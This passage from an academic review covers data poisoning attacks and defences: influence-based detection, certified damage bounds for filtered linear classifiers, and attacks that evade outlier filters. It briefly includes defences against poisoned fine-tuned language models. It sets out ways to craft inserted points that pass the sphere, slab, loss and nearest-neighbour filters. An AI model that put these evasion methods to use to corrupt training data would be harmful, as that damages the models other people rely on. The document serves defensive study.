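Koh and Liang also used influence to find bad labels. They randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then estimated how much the loss on each email would rise if they removed it from the training set. Checking emails in order from the highest estimate to the lowest uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking them in order from the highest training loss.

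An attacker can defeat a simple ranking of this kind by inserting many similar points, which do great damage together but don't stand out individually. With ten points at −1 and ten at 21, the estimated effect of removing any single point is 0.55, whether it is clean or poisoned.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, nevertheless assume that effective poison has unusually high influence. Their defence for language models fine-tuned to summarise documents selects the most influential training examples, checks them for signs such as toxic language or factual errors, and reverses their effect on the model. They report that 85–92% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and that it restored 85% of the model's original behaviour on average. When attackers tried to evade it, for example by using examples with only moderate influence, it restored 78–82%.

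Other defences look for changes in influence. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, an early version of the paper on one such method, reports that even advanced influence estimates could not reliably trace a wrong prediction back to the poison that caused it. The method therefore transforms the affected test image and looks for training points whose influence on it drops sharply. Li et al. (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, tested the method against three image-poisoning attacks on three data sets. Removing the effect of the points it identified, by retraining without them or by other means, worked better than doing the same with the points found by five other detection methods.

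*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the combined influence of a group of training examples. Li and colleagues reason that a small set of poisoned image–text pairs must reinforce one another to change a model, which tends to leave repeated phrases or unusual matches between images and text. Their filter looks for these patterns before training, without calculating influence scores. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it removed examples from data that contained no poison.

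## Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017): how the damage bound is derived

An influence estimate can help an attacker find a damaging point, but it can't rule out a worse one. A defender would rather have a limit on the damage from any attack. Steinhardt and colleagues derived an approximate limit for a defender who filters out outliers and then trains a linear classifier. Their algorithm calculates the limit and builds a candidate attack at the same time, so the defender can see the gap between the limit and the damage that attack causes.

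The bound is the sum of a model's average loss on the clean data and ε times its loss on the worst point that the filter would accept. It depends on the assumptions that the clean training set is large enough to represent new data and that the clean outliers the filter removes have little effect on the model.

### The defender and the feasible set

The game is as described in the first section, with D_c for the n clean points and D_p for the εn inserted ones. The feasible set F contains every combination of features and label that the defender's filter accepts. The defender discards all points outside F, then finds the parameters θ with the lowest total loss on the remaining points. For simplicity, θ can be any vector of length ρ or less, whereas a standard SVM penalises large weights. The score is ⟨θ, x⟩, with no constant b.

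Let θ̂ be the trained model and L(θ̂) its average loss on new data. The quantity to bound is

max over D_p of L(θ̂),

the test loss under the most damaging choice of εn points. A limit on the hinge loss also limits the error rate, because a misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. If the average hinge loss is at most 0.06, the classifier gets at most 6% of examples wrong.

The basic bound applies to fixed filters, whose feasible set F stays the same whatever the attacker inserts. One example is a text filter that accepts only documents made up of words on an approved list. A fixed filter removes every point outside F before training, so those points have no effect and the attacker loses nothing by choosing only points inside F. A filter fitted to the data it receives is different, because even a point that it later removes can shift it. Steinhardt and colleagues treated that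 case separately.

### The sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt and colleagues studied two filters based on the centre of each class, which is the mean of its points. Let μ_y be the centre of class y and μ_−y the centre of the other class. The sphere filter accepts a point (x, y) if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

so the point has to lie within a distance r_y of its own class centre. The slab filter accepts the point if

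|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y.

This condition depends only on the point's position along the line through the two centres. The inner product is the point's distance from μ_y along that line times the distance between the centres.

Suppose the positive and negative centres are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the radius is 2 and the slab threshold is 1. The centres are 2 apart, so the slab filter allows a positive point to be at most 0.5 from its centre along the line between the centres. A positive point at the negative centre, (−1, 0), just passes the sphere filter, but the slab filter removes it. A positive point at (1, 3) passes the slab filter but not the sphere filter, and one at (1, 1.9) passes both.

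On its own, the slab filter lets the attacker place a point any distance away at right angles to the line between the centres. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same three researchers call the sphere filter essential because it limits how far an inserted point can be from the clean data.

The defender sets the thresholds so that the filter removes a chosen share of the data, for example 30%. In the fixed version, the filters use the true class centres, like the filter in the first section. Steinhardt and colleagues analysed these oracle filters because a successful attack on one would suggest that any filter that has to estimate the centres is vulnerable too.

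### From test loss to training loss

Finding the worst-case test loss is a bilevel problem, so Steinhardt and colleagues replaced it with an easier one in three steps.

| Original quantity | Replacement | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on new data | Average loss on the clean training points | Approximately equal |
| Loss on the clean training points | Loss on the clean points plus loss on the inserted points that pass the filter | Replacement is never smaller |
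| Model trained only on points that pass the filter | Model trained on all clean points plus the inserted points that pass | Approximately the same loss |

Training loss is a good substitute for test loss only if the model doesn't overfit. Here the attacker influences the choice of model after seeing the clean data, so the two losses have to be close for every θ the defender might learn. Steinhardt and colleagues use standard statistical arguments to show that they are, given enough data and suitable regularisation. For a linear classifier with hinge loss, the largest possible gap is roughly proportional to ρR/√n, where R is the greatest length of a clean feature vector. Quadrupling the amount of clean data therefore halves this gap.

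In the two-feature example from the section on Biggio and colleagues, the second feature is zero for every clean training point. If it is sometimes non-zero in new data, the approximation fails, because the tilted boundary can cause a high test loss even though the clean training loss is zero.

Because the hinge loss is never negative, adding the loss on the inserted points to the loss on clean data gives an upper bound on the clean loss. It also makes the problem much easier, because the attacker then tries to maximise the same quantity that the learner minimises. Without this step, the attacker maximises the loss on clean data alone, while the learner minimises the loss on clean and inserted data together. But the total can be high just because the model fits the inserted points badly, even if it still works well on clean data.

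The last replacement ignores the clean points that the filter removes. Suppose 95% of the clean points lie at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the other 5% at (0, 5) or (0, −5), with (1, 0) and (0, 5) labelled positive. A sphere filter with radius 2 removes the 5%, which are about 4.8 from their class centres. In the remaining data, the second feature is always 0. If the trained model gives that feature no weight, points like the removed ones get a score of 0 and a hinge loss of 1, so the test loss is 0.05 before any attack. A model trained on all the clean points could fit them with zero hinge loss, so the calculated bound for ε = 0 would be zero.

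This example was chosen to make the filter fail, and Steinhardt and colleagues expect the effect to be small if the filter is not too aggressive. An attacker might also place points so that a fitted filter discards especially useful clean data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* leaves out that possibility too.

After the three steps, the quantity to calculate is

M = max over D_p in F of min over θ of (1/n) × (total loss of θ on D_c and D_p).

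If both approximations hold, the worst-case test loss is at most about M.

### Letting the learner move first

In M, the attacker chooses the points first and the learner responds with the best θ. If the learner instead chooses θ first, the attacker can choose points knowing θ, so the resulting loss is at least M. Swapping the maximum and the minimum therefore gives an upper bound on M.

The swap also simplifies the attack. Once θ is fixed, each inserted point adds its own loss regardless of the others, so the attacker does best to insert εn copies of whichever accepted point has the highest loss. The limit becomes

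U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any point in F).

Every allowed θ gives a valid upper limit on M. At θ = 0 every point has a hinge loss of 1, which gives a useless limit of 1 + ε. The defender therefore searches for the θ with the lowest U. If the loss is convex in θ, so is U, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. This is true for any F, even a set of separate points.

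To evaluate U, the defender has to find the worst accepted point. For the sphere filter there is a formula. Like the best attack point in Kloft and Laskov's analysis, the worst point of class y is on the edge of the sphere, in the direction that lowers y·score fastest. Its loss is

max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖).

The limit is therefore low if some set of weights puts each class centre far on the correct side of the decision boundary, relative to the radius of that class's sphere. If the defender uses the sphere and slab filters together, standard software can find the worst point by minimising a linear function over a convex set.

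Word counts in documents must be whole numbers, which makes the search harder. Steinhardt and colleagues allowed fractional counts during the search, then rounded them at random to get actual attack points. Allowing fractions enlarges the feasible set, so it can only raise the limit on M. But rounding can move a point outside the region the filter accepts, which may weaken the attack.

Without a filter, the second part of U would be infinite for every θ except zero, because the hinge loss has no maximum. A learner that minimised the number of errors would avoid this problem, since one inserted point can add only one error. According to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks*, an attacker could then raise the error on the clean training data by at most ε, even with no filter. But minimising the number of errors is computationally hard.

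### A worked example with one feature

In a simple example, half the clean points are at +1 and labelled positive, and the other half are at −1 and labelled negative, so these are also the class centres. The score of a point x is θx.

Suppose the sphere filter accepts points within 2 of their class centre. Positive points can then lie anywhere from −1 to 3, and negative ones from −3 to 1. For a positive θ, the worst accepted points are a positive one at −1 and a negative one at +1. Both have a loss of 1 + θ, so

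U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + ε(1 + θ).

If ε is below 1, the clean loss falls faster than the second term rises as θ goes from 0 to 1. Beyond 1, the clean loss stays at zero while the second term keeps rising. The best choice is therefore θ = 1, which gives a bound of 2ε. With 3% inserted points, the hinge loss can be at most 0.06 and the error rate at most 6%.

No attack of this size does any damage. While θ is below 1, increasing θ slightly lowers the loss on each clean point by the same small amount and raises the loss on any accepted point by at most that amount. So if there are fewer inserted points than clean ones, training ends with θ at 1 or higher, and every clean point is classified correctly with zero hinge loss. The whole bound of 2ε comes from the loss on the inserted points.

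The bound can also be close to the actual damage. Suppose the twenty clean points are the same, but the filter accepts anything within 22 of its class centre. The attacker inserts one negative point at 21, so ε is 5%. The lowest value of U is 1.05, at θ = 0. Training gives θ = −1/21, which misclassifies all twenty clean points with an average loss of about 1.048. The inserted point has zero loss, so including it in the total barely loosens the bound. Steinhardt and colleagues note that including the inserted points is generally a fairly tight step when the model fits the poisoned data well.

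If the radius is 0.5 instead, positive points can lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and negative ones between −1.5 and −0.5. At θ = 2, the worst accepted points score exactly 1 on their correct side, so they have no loss. The clean points have no loss either, so the bound is 0 for any ε. If θ can't exceed 1, the worst accepted points have a loss of 0.5, and the bound rises to 0.5ε. The bound therefore depends on how large the defender allows the weights to be, as well as on the filter.

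A slab filter can have the same effect as a smaller sphere. In the earlier example with centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), suppose all the clean points lie at these centres. With only the sphere filter of radius 2, the bound is again 2ε. Adding the slab filter with threshold 1 reduces it to 0, provided the weight on the first feature can reach 2. The attacker can still move points a long way along the second feature, but this doesn't affect a classifier that gives that feature no weight.

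### Algorithm 1, step by step

Real data has too many features to minimise U by hand. Steinhardt and colleagues used an online learning algorithm, which updates a model after each new example. Here the new examples are the attack points, and the algorithm itself generates them. It starts with θ = 0 and repeats the following steps εn times:

1. Find the accepted point with the highest loss under the current θ.
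2. Calculate U(θ) and keep it if it is the lowest value so far.
3. Calculate the gradient of the average clean loss, and add ε times the gradient of the loss on the point just found.
4. Subtract this gradient from a running total z, which starts at zero.
5. Set the new θ to z/λ.
6. Add the point to the candidate attack.

The number λ starts at 1/η, where η is the step size. The algorithm increases λ only when θ would otherwise be longer than ρ.

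With 200 clean points, ε = 10%, η = 1 and ρ = 2, the algorithm runs for 20 rounds on the one-feature example with a radius of 2. Every accepted point has the same loss in the first round. We assume that the algorithm picks the positive point at −1 in this round and whenever there is another tie.

| Round | Current θ | Average clean loss | Highest loss of an accepted point | U(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
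| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

At first the clean points push θ up quickly. Once θ is above 1, the clean points have no loss, so only the attack points affect θ, and they pull it down by 0.1 per round. In round 11 the algorithm finds the lowest possible value of U, which is 0.20, or 2ε.

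The candidate attack adds 20 positive points at −1. The lowest possible training loss after this attack is 0.20 per clean point, which equals the upper limit, so M is exactly 0.20. But the model trained on the poisoned data still classifies every clean point correctly. The algorithm searches for points that raise the total training loss, and the best attack by that measure can be harmless.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* describes the same weakness at small ε. When no model can fit both the clean and the poisoned points, training may fit the clean ones and accept a high loss on the few poisoned ones. A candidate attack that reaches M is therefore not enough to show that a filter is vulnerable. Someone still has to train a model on the poisoned data and test it, as Steinhardt and colleagues did.

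### Why the limit and the attack end up close together

Proposition 1 in the paper relates the two results of the algorithm. Let U* be the lowest value of U it finds, and let A be the training loss after the candidate attack, also divided by n. Then

A ≤ M ≤ U*, and U* − A ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn).

In online learning, an algorithm must choose each model before it sees the next example. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The right-hand side above is therefore the average regret per round.

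In each round, the algorithm's loss is the average clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new attack point. Because that point is the worst one for the current model, this loss equals U(θ). U* is the lowest of these values, so it can't be greater than their average.

If the same θ is used in all εn rounds, its average loss is the average clean loss plus the total loss on the attack points divided by n. This equals the total training loss on the clean data and attack points together, divided by n. The best single θ is therefore the model that the defender would learn after the attack, and its average loss is A. By the definition of regret, the average of the U values exceeds A by the average regret, so U* exceeds A by at most the average regret.

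In the example, the 20 values of U average 0.29 if the slope of the hinge loss at its corner is taken as zero. The average regret is 0.09, so the proposition allows a gap of up to 0.09, but the actual gap is zero.

For a convex loss and a suitable step size, the regret of algorithms like this one grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret shrinks as the data set grows. At a fixed ε, quadrupling the clean data halves the guaranteed gap. A defender who wants a lower U* can also run the algorithm for more than εn rounds, since every θ gives a valid upper bound on M.

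M is the highest training loss that any attack can cause, so A is a lower limit on M even if the algorithm's attack points don't form the best attack. One reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues at first doubted this but accepted it after the authors replied. The reviewer also asked why the points from the first εn rounds should make a good attack. The version of the algorithm in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* runs some extra rounds before it starts collecting points, so it doesn't use points found while the model was still poor.

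A small gap means that the algorithm has calculated M accurately, not that M is close to the worst test loss. In the one-feature example, the gap is zero, but M is 0.20 and the worst clean loss is 0.

### The same bound without a finite sample

Suya and colleagues later proved a similar bound for an idealised learner that trains on the whole clean distribution instead of a sample. The attacker can only use points from a fixed set, and the learner discards no clean data. The training loss on clean data is then the same as the test loss, so neither of Steinhardt and colleagues' approximations is necessary. For the best possible attack,

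error rate ≤ (clean loss of the clean model) + ε × ℓ(S).

Here S is the range of scores, ignoring b, that the clean model gives to the permitted points, and ℓ(S) is the loss on a point with a score of S on the wrong side, which is 1 + S for the hinge loss.

This formula is easy to calculate but can give a much looser bound than U. In the one-feature example with a radius of 2, accepted points lie between −3 and 3. If the clean model has θ = 1, then S is 6 and the bound is 7ε, compared with 2ε from U. The bound is looser partly because the formula uses the same range for both labels. Suya and colleagues point out that the clean model may not give the tightest bound, since another model might have a smaller range of scores. They suggest that filters may work by reducing this range.

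Suya and colleagues found the exact worst case in one simplified setting, where the data has one feature, the two classes are equally common and have Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the classifier's weight can only be +1 or −1. Under mild conditions on the permitted range, the best attack puts all its positive points at the far end of the negative side and all its negative points at the far end of the positive side. This reverses the sign of the weight if the budget or range is large enough, and otherwise only moves the boundary.

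Steinhardt, Koh and Liang also proved that an attacker can always do the maximum damage by using the whole budget if all clean examples are in the permitted set. A filter that removes some clean points can break this condition.

### What "certified" means here

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls a method for checking models sound if it confirms a property only when the model has it, and complete if it confirms the property whenever the model has it. The paper uses "certification" for methods that are sound but may be incomplete.

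By this standard, U* is a certified limit on M but not on the test loss. Adding the loss on the inserted points and letting the learner move first can only make the limit too high, so the method is incomplete, and in the one-feature example it fails to confirm that the model is safe. Treating training loss as test loss, or ignoring the clean points that the filter removes, can make the limit too low. The method is sound for the test loss only if those approximations hold, and Steinhardt and colleagues call their bounds approximate. One reviewer thought the approximations left "loose ends", and another warned that readers might misunderstand the word "certificate" because it has a strong meaning in complexity theory.

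The method also needs the clean data to calculate the clean loss and, for the oracle filters, to find the class centres, so a defender who has only a mixture of clean and poisoned points can't run it. Steinhardt and colleagues state this limit, and they intend the bounds for assessing a defence during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. For example, someone building an image classifier could test a filter on several well-understood image collections before relying on it elsewhere. How much this helps depends on how closely those collections resemble the data the classifier will later receive.

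A defender who has only the mixed data can still make a weaker check. The total loss on all the data received, including any points the filter removed, is at least the total loss on the clean points. If that total is low, the model must fit the clean points well, whichever ones they are. This check applies only to one model and one data set, and it is inconclusive if the total is high.

Steinhardt and colleagues also acknowledge that needing a convex loss limits their method. The definition of M assumes that training finds the model with the lowest possible loss, which is realistic for an SVM but not for most neural networks. Without convexity, the algorithm may also fail to find a low value of U, and the gap between the bound and the attack may never close.

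Each result also applies only to a particular data set, loss, set of allowed weights and filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* left open whether the method could cover other filters, such as one that discards the points with the highest loss under a model trained on all the data. That filter is hard to include because its feasible set depends on a model the attacker has already influenced.

The bound limits only the average loss. If the error rate on 1,000 new examples is at most 6%, an attacker may still be able to choose which 60 the model gets wrong. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the method can't certify that the model will give the same answer for a particular test example. Their method and that of Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify individual predictions by combining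 the votes of many models. For small models, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* calculates the exact worst case by treating the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. That result holds for one fixed starting point and one order of the training data.

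## What the bound showed on four data sets

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated their bound for a linear SVM on two image and two document data sets. When the filters used the true class centres, the image classifiers withstood every attack the researchers tried, even with 30% inserted points. On film reviews, 3% inserted points nearly doubled the error. When the filters used centres estimated from poisoned data, a large attack also seriously damaged the image classifiers.

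### The data and the filters

| Data set | Task | Training examples | Features | Error without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | About 1% |
| Dogfish | Photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | About 1% |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,166 | 3% |
| IMDB | Favourable or unfavourable film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% |

The features are pixels for the digits and the outputs of the Inception network for the photographs. For the emails and reviews, each feature records the use of one word.

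The defender applied the sphere and slab filters together. The main experiments used the oracle versions, with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data.

### Images behind an oracle filter

At ε = 30%, the attacker could add about 3,900 digits to MNIST 1–7 or 540 photographs to Dogfish. The calculated limits on the error rate were 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish, subject to the two approximations in the derivation. The highest test error any attack achieved was 4%.

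On both data sets, the training loss after the candidate attack matched the upper limit, as the theory predicts. The limit was also close to the actual damage, except at small ε. The trained model fitted the inserted points almost perfectly, so nearly all the remaining loss came from clean points. Steinhardt and colleagues think the model fitted the inserted points so well because any point that passed the filter was easy to fit without making the model much worse elsewhere.

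On MNIST 1–7, the algorithm put most of its points, all with the same label, close to a single position on the edge of the feasible set, although it could have spread them over the whole set.

Steinhardt and colleagues compared this attack with two simpler ones. The first moved the inserted points by gradient steps to raise the test loss, as in earlier work by Biggio and colleagues and by Mei and Zhu. The second inserted copies of clean points with their labels flipped, if the copies passed the filter. Both did considerably less damage. The gradient attack seemed to get stuck in local optima, and label flipping seemed too weak.

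The 10% limit for Dogfish is less secure than the 7% limit for MNIST, because Dogfish has more features than training images. The derivation assumes that a model with a low training loss also has a low test loss. When Suya and colleagues later attacked Dogfish without a filter, with 3% inserted points, the error was 6.5% on the clean training images and 31.8% on the test images. The attacker had seen the test images and could exploit their peculiarities. The experiment shows how badly the assumption can fail on a small data set, but it doesn't contradict the limit, which applies to a filtered classifier.

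### Why the limit was loose for text

The attack on IMDB raised the test error from 12% to 23% by adding 750 reviews to 25,000 (ε = 3%). The added reviews passed the filter, and because the filter used the true centres, the attack could not have worked by shifting them.

On both text data sets, the upper limit was far above the damage the attack caused. One reason is that the limit allows fractional word counts, which can raise it a lot when there are many words. Suppose the class centre is at zero, the sphere has a radius of 2, and the classifier gives each of 100 words a weight of 1. A point with 0.2 of every word is 2 from the centre and changes the score by 20. A real document at that distance can contain four different words once each, which changes the score by only 4.

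The attack may also have missed the most damaging real documents. For Enron, Steinhardt and colleagues used optimisation software that searches for whole-number solutions, but it found only approximate ones. IMDB was too large for this software, so they used the random rounding described earlier. The limit and the attack are guaranteed to end up close together only if the worst accepted point is found in every round, and neither method was certain to find it.

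The worst training loss therefore lies between the two results, but for text the algorithm does not show where. The rise to 23% came from an attack that used whole-number word counts, so the worst possible attack does at least that much damage. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later found stronger attacks on the same data. Label flipping again had little success, and the gradient attack does not apply to whole-number features.

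### A filter that learns from poisoned data

When the filter estimates the class centres from poisoned data, copies of a single point may no longer be the best attack, because a damaging point might pass the filter only if other inserted points have moved the centre towards it. The attacker therefore has to choose all the points together.

Steinhardt and colleagues simplified this problem by replacing the set of εn points with a probability distribution, which may give any weight to any point. The limit becomes

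Ũ(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest average loss of θ under an accepted distribution).

A distribution is accepted if all its points pass the filter that it helps to create. Allowing any weights gives the attacker more options, so it can raise the bound but cannot lower it.

For an SVM with these filters, the worst distribution needs at most four points. Two inserted points with the same label and positive hinge loss can both be moved to their weighted average without changing the class mean, so the filter doesn't change either. The new position passes the filter because each class's accepted region is convex once the centres are fixed. The total loss also stays the same because the hinge loss is linear wherever it is positive.

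The same argument applies to two points with zero loss, which the attacker might add just to shift the centres. The attacker therefore needs at most one point with positive loss and one with zero loss in each class.

Once the weights of these four points are fixed, the problem depends only on the inner products between seven vectors: the four attack points, the two clean class means and θ. The inner products form a 7 × 7 matrix, however many features the data has. The filter's conditions and the loss are linear in the entries of this matrix, which must have no negative eigenvalues. This makes the problem a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve, and the attacker can recover the points from the solution. Steinhardt and colleagues then repeated the calculation with randomly chosen weights and kept the worst result. (Their printed formula for the poisoned class mean omits ε,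 which anyone implementing the method has to put back.)

With a fitted filter, the guarantee in Proposition 1 no longer holds, because the algorithm can't combine the points from all its rounds into one attack. Two distributions may each pass the filter fitted to them, but a mixture of the two results in a different filter and may not pass it. The researchers instead sampled a separate attack from each round's distribution and kept the most damaging one. That attack may fall well short of the limit, however large the data set.

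The random choice of weights also weakens the limit, because the calculated value of Ũ will be too low if the search misses the worst weights.

### How the attack rotates the slab

If the attacker moves one class centre sideways, the line between the two centres turns, and the slab turns with it.

The earlier example has centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a sphere radius of 2 and a slab threshold of 1. Suppose there are 50 clean points at each centre. An oracle filter would reject a positive point at (−1, 2), which is about 2.8 from its class centre and far outside the slab.

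Now the attacker inserts 30 positive points there, so ε is 30%. The positive mean moves to (0.25, 0.75). The inserted points are now about 1.8 from that mean, and their value in the slab test falls from 4 to about 0.6. They and all the clean points pass both filters. With 23 inserted points, the slab filter would still have rejected them. An SVM could fit all the points in this example, so the example shows only how inserted points move the filter.

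This kind of attack also did great damage on real data. At ε = 30%, the error on MNIST 1–7 rose from 1% to 40%, and the average hinge loss rose from 0.03 to 0.69. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22% and the loss from 0.05 to 0.59. In the MNIST attack, the attacker put almost all the weight on one point. That point shifted its class centre and ended up far beyond the centre of the other class. The limits of 7% and 10% apply only to filters with fixed centres, so these results don't contradict them.

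Smaller attacks did not have this effect. With up to 5% inserted points, the highest training loss on MNIST 1–7 was 0.12, and Steinhardt and colleagues call the data set safe at this level. The results for Dogfish were similar. But a hinge loss of 0.12 allows an error rate of up to 12%, so this assurance is weaker than the one for the oracle filter, which held against six times as many points.

### Do more features make a data set easier to poison?

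Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the weakness of IMDB to its large number of mostly irrelevant features. Reviews can differ in each extra word, so the sphere has to be larger to accept ordinary ones. A word unrelated to whether a review is favourable gives the attacker this extra room without moving the class centres further apart or helping the classifier.

In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) proved a related result for linear and logistic regression when the defender limits the influence of individual points during training, either by clipping their gradients or by using a type of median. With H clean points and P poisoned ones, the attacker can make gradient descent stall at any model they choose if there are at least 169H²/P² features.

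The proof relies on the fact that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The clean points pull the model in many directions and largely cancel out, while the attacker can make all the inserted points pull the same way.

The theorem does not apply directly to IMDB. At ε = 3%, it would require about 188,000 features, roughly twice as many as IMDB has. It also assumes that the clean data has no preferred direction, which is not true of word counts, and that there are far more clean points than features.

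The number of features is also a poor guide to which data sets are more vulnerable. Costa and colleagues attacked logistic regression on eight data sets without a filter. With 5% inserted points, accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on a set of banknotes with only four features, but by less than 3 points on radar data with 33. They suggest that poisoning may do less damage when the clean points lie far from the decision boundary, or when the points an attacker is allowed to insert have little influence on the model. They did not measure either effect, and they say their experiments do not establish a general rule.

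### Separation, spread and room for the attacker

Suya and colleagues proposed measuring a data set along the one direction that matters most to a linear classifier, the direction of its weights when trained on clean data. They used three quantities:

- the separation, or the distance between the average scores of the two classes;
- the spread, or the standard deviation of the scores within a class;
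- the size, or the range of scores that the classifier gives to permitted attack points.

Their bound on the damage grows with the size. The other part of the bound is the clean loss, which tends to be lower when the separation is greater and the spread is smaller. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the size, separation and spread but not the classifier's predictions, so they compared ratios. A data set should be harder to poison if its separation is large compared with both its spread and its size.

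They compared these ratios with the damage from the four attacks on unfiltered SVMs mentioned earlier. The table shows the best attack on each data set at ε = 3%. Adult contains census records, and the other added data sets are pairs of MNIST digits.

| Data set | Clean error | Increase in error, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
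| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

(The increase of about 9 points given earlier for Dogfish appears to be the total error after the attack, 8.7%.)

The ratios broadly correspond to the damage. For IMDB, separation divided by size is 0.002, lower than for any data set in the table. This fits Steinhardt and colleagues' explanation that the attacker has a lot of room.

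A model with a low clean error can still be vulnerable to poisoning. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but the attack still raised the error by 33 percentage points.

Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues calculated its ratios from test points that the clean classifier got right. With all test points included, its separation is 1.45 times its spread, close to the figure for Enron, although the attack did about a tenth as much damage on Adult as on Enron. They argue that these are the right points to measure because an attack can add errors only among points the clean classifier got right. The argument is reasonable, but relying on it makes Adult weaker evidence for the theory.

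### Changing one property at a time

Comparing a few data sets can show only a correlation, so Suya and colleagues also altered MNIST 1–7. They first let the attacker use pixel values above the normal maximum of 1. They left the clean images unchanged, so separation and spread stayed the same. As the maximum rose to 10, the damage grew from 2.4 to 15.6 points. Images with pixel values above 1 could not exist in practice, but the test isolates the effect of giving the attacker a wider range.

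They then replaced images far from the decision boundary with copies of images close to it. With 30% of the images replaced, the clean error was still about 1%, but the damage rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points. The ratio of separation to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55, but the ratio of separation to size also fell, by about half, so this test could not show which change was responsible for the added damage.

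The sphere and slab filters limit where the attacker can insert points without changing the classes. On MNIST 1–7 with 10% inserted points, they cut the damage from 7.7 to 1.0 percentage points, although the clean error doubled to 2.4%. On Enron at ε = 3%, they cut the damage only from 31.9 to 25.6 points. Enron's ratio of separation to size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the ratio for MNIST 4–9, but its damage was still about four times as great as on MNIST 4–9. The filters had left the overlap between spam and legitimate email almost unchanged.

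Suya and colleagues also calculated Steinhardt and colleagues' upper limit without a filter. At ε = 3%, it was 20.1% for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The ratios suggest that MNIST 1–7 is hard to poison even without a filter, but the limit is too loose to prove it.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives evidence that class separation also matters for a different kind of attack, which raises the error on one group of similar inputs. In tests with synthetic data and linear SVMs, most groups were easy to attack when the classes were hard to separate. When the classes were well separated, the groups lay further from the decision boundary, and the attacker needed more points.

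A defender can sometimes improve the separation by choosing better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Better networks gave higher ratios of separation to spread and of separation to size, and less damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. However, the networks' training data had included trucks and ships. When Suya and colleagues removed both classes from that data, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for the ratio to spread and −0.90 for the ratio to size.

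## Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018): attacks that pass the outlier filters

On the text data sets, Steinhardt and colleagues had left a wide gap between the damage they could cause and the damage they could rule out. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same three researchers designed points to pass the filters that defenders commonly use. By adding 3% more points, they raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever of five filters the defender chose. The attacks did much less damage to the image classifiers.

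The paper also includes a theorem on how many distinct points an attacker needs. Later researchers proved how many inserted points it takes to make a learner produce a particular model.

### Five filters, tested one at a time

The defender can use any of these filters:

| Filter | Points it removes |
|---|---|
| Sphere | Those far from the mean of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class mean along the line between the two means |
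| Loss | Those with the highest loss under a model trained on all the data |
| Singular vectors | Those with a large component outside the few directions that account for most of the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

The defender fits the chosen filter to the mixed clean and poisoned data, removes the most unusual-looking 5% of each class, and trains a linear SVM on the rest. Koh and colleagues ran each attack against each of five filters and scored it by the smallest rise in test error, so an attack that one filter stops counts as a failure even if it gets past the other four.

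The attacker knows as much as in the certified-defence game and also sees the test examples in advance.

### Crowding points together and obeying the filter

A few points can strongly affect some filters. If an attacker puts six points in the same place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps all six, however far they are from the clean data. Tight groups also help the attacker against the singular-vector filter, because a large enough group adds its own direction to those the filter treats as normal. They help against the loss filter too, since fitting fifty points in one place reduces a model's total loss more than fitting one stray point.

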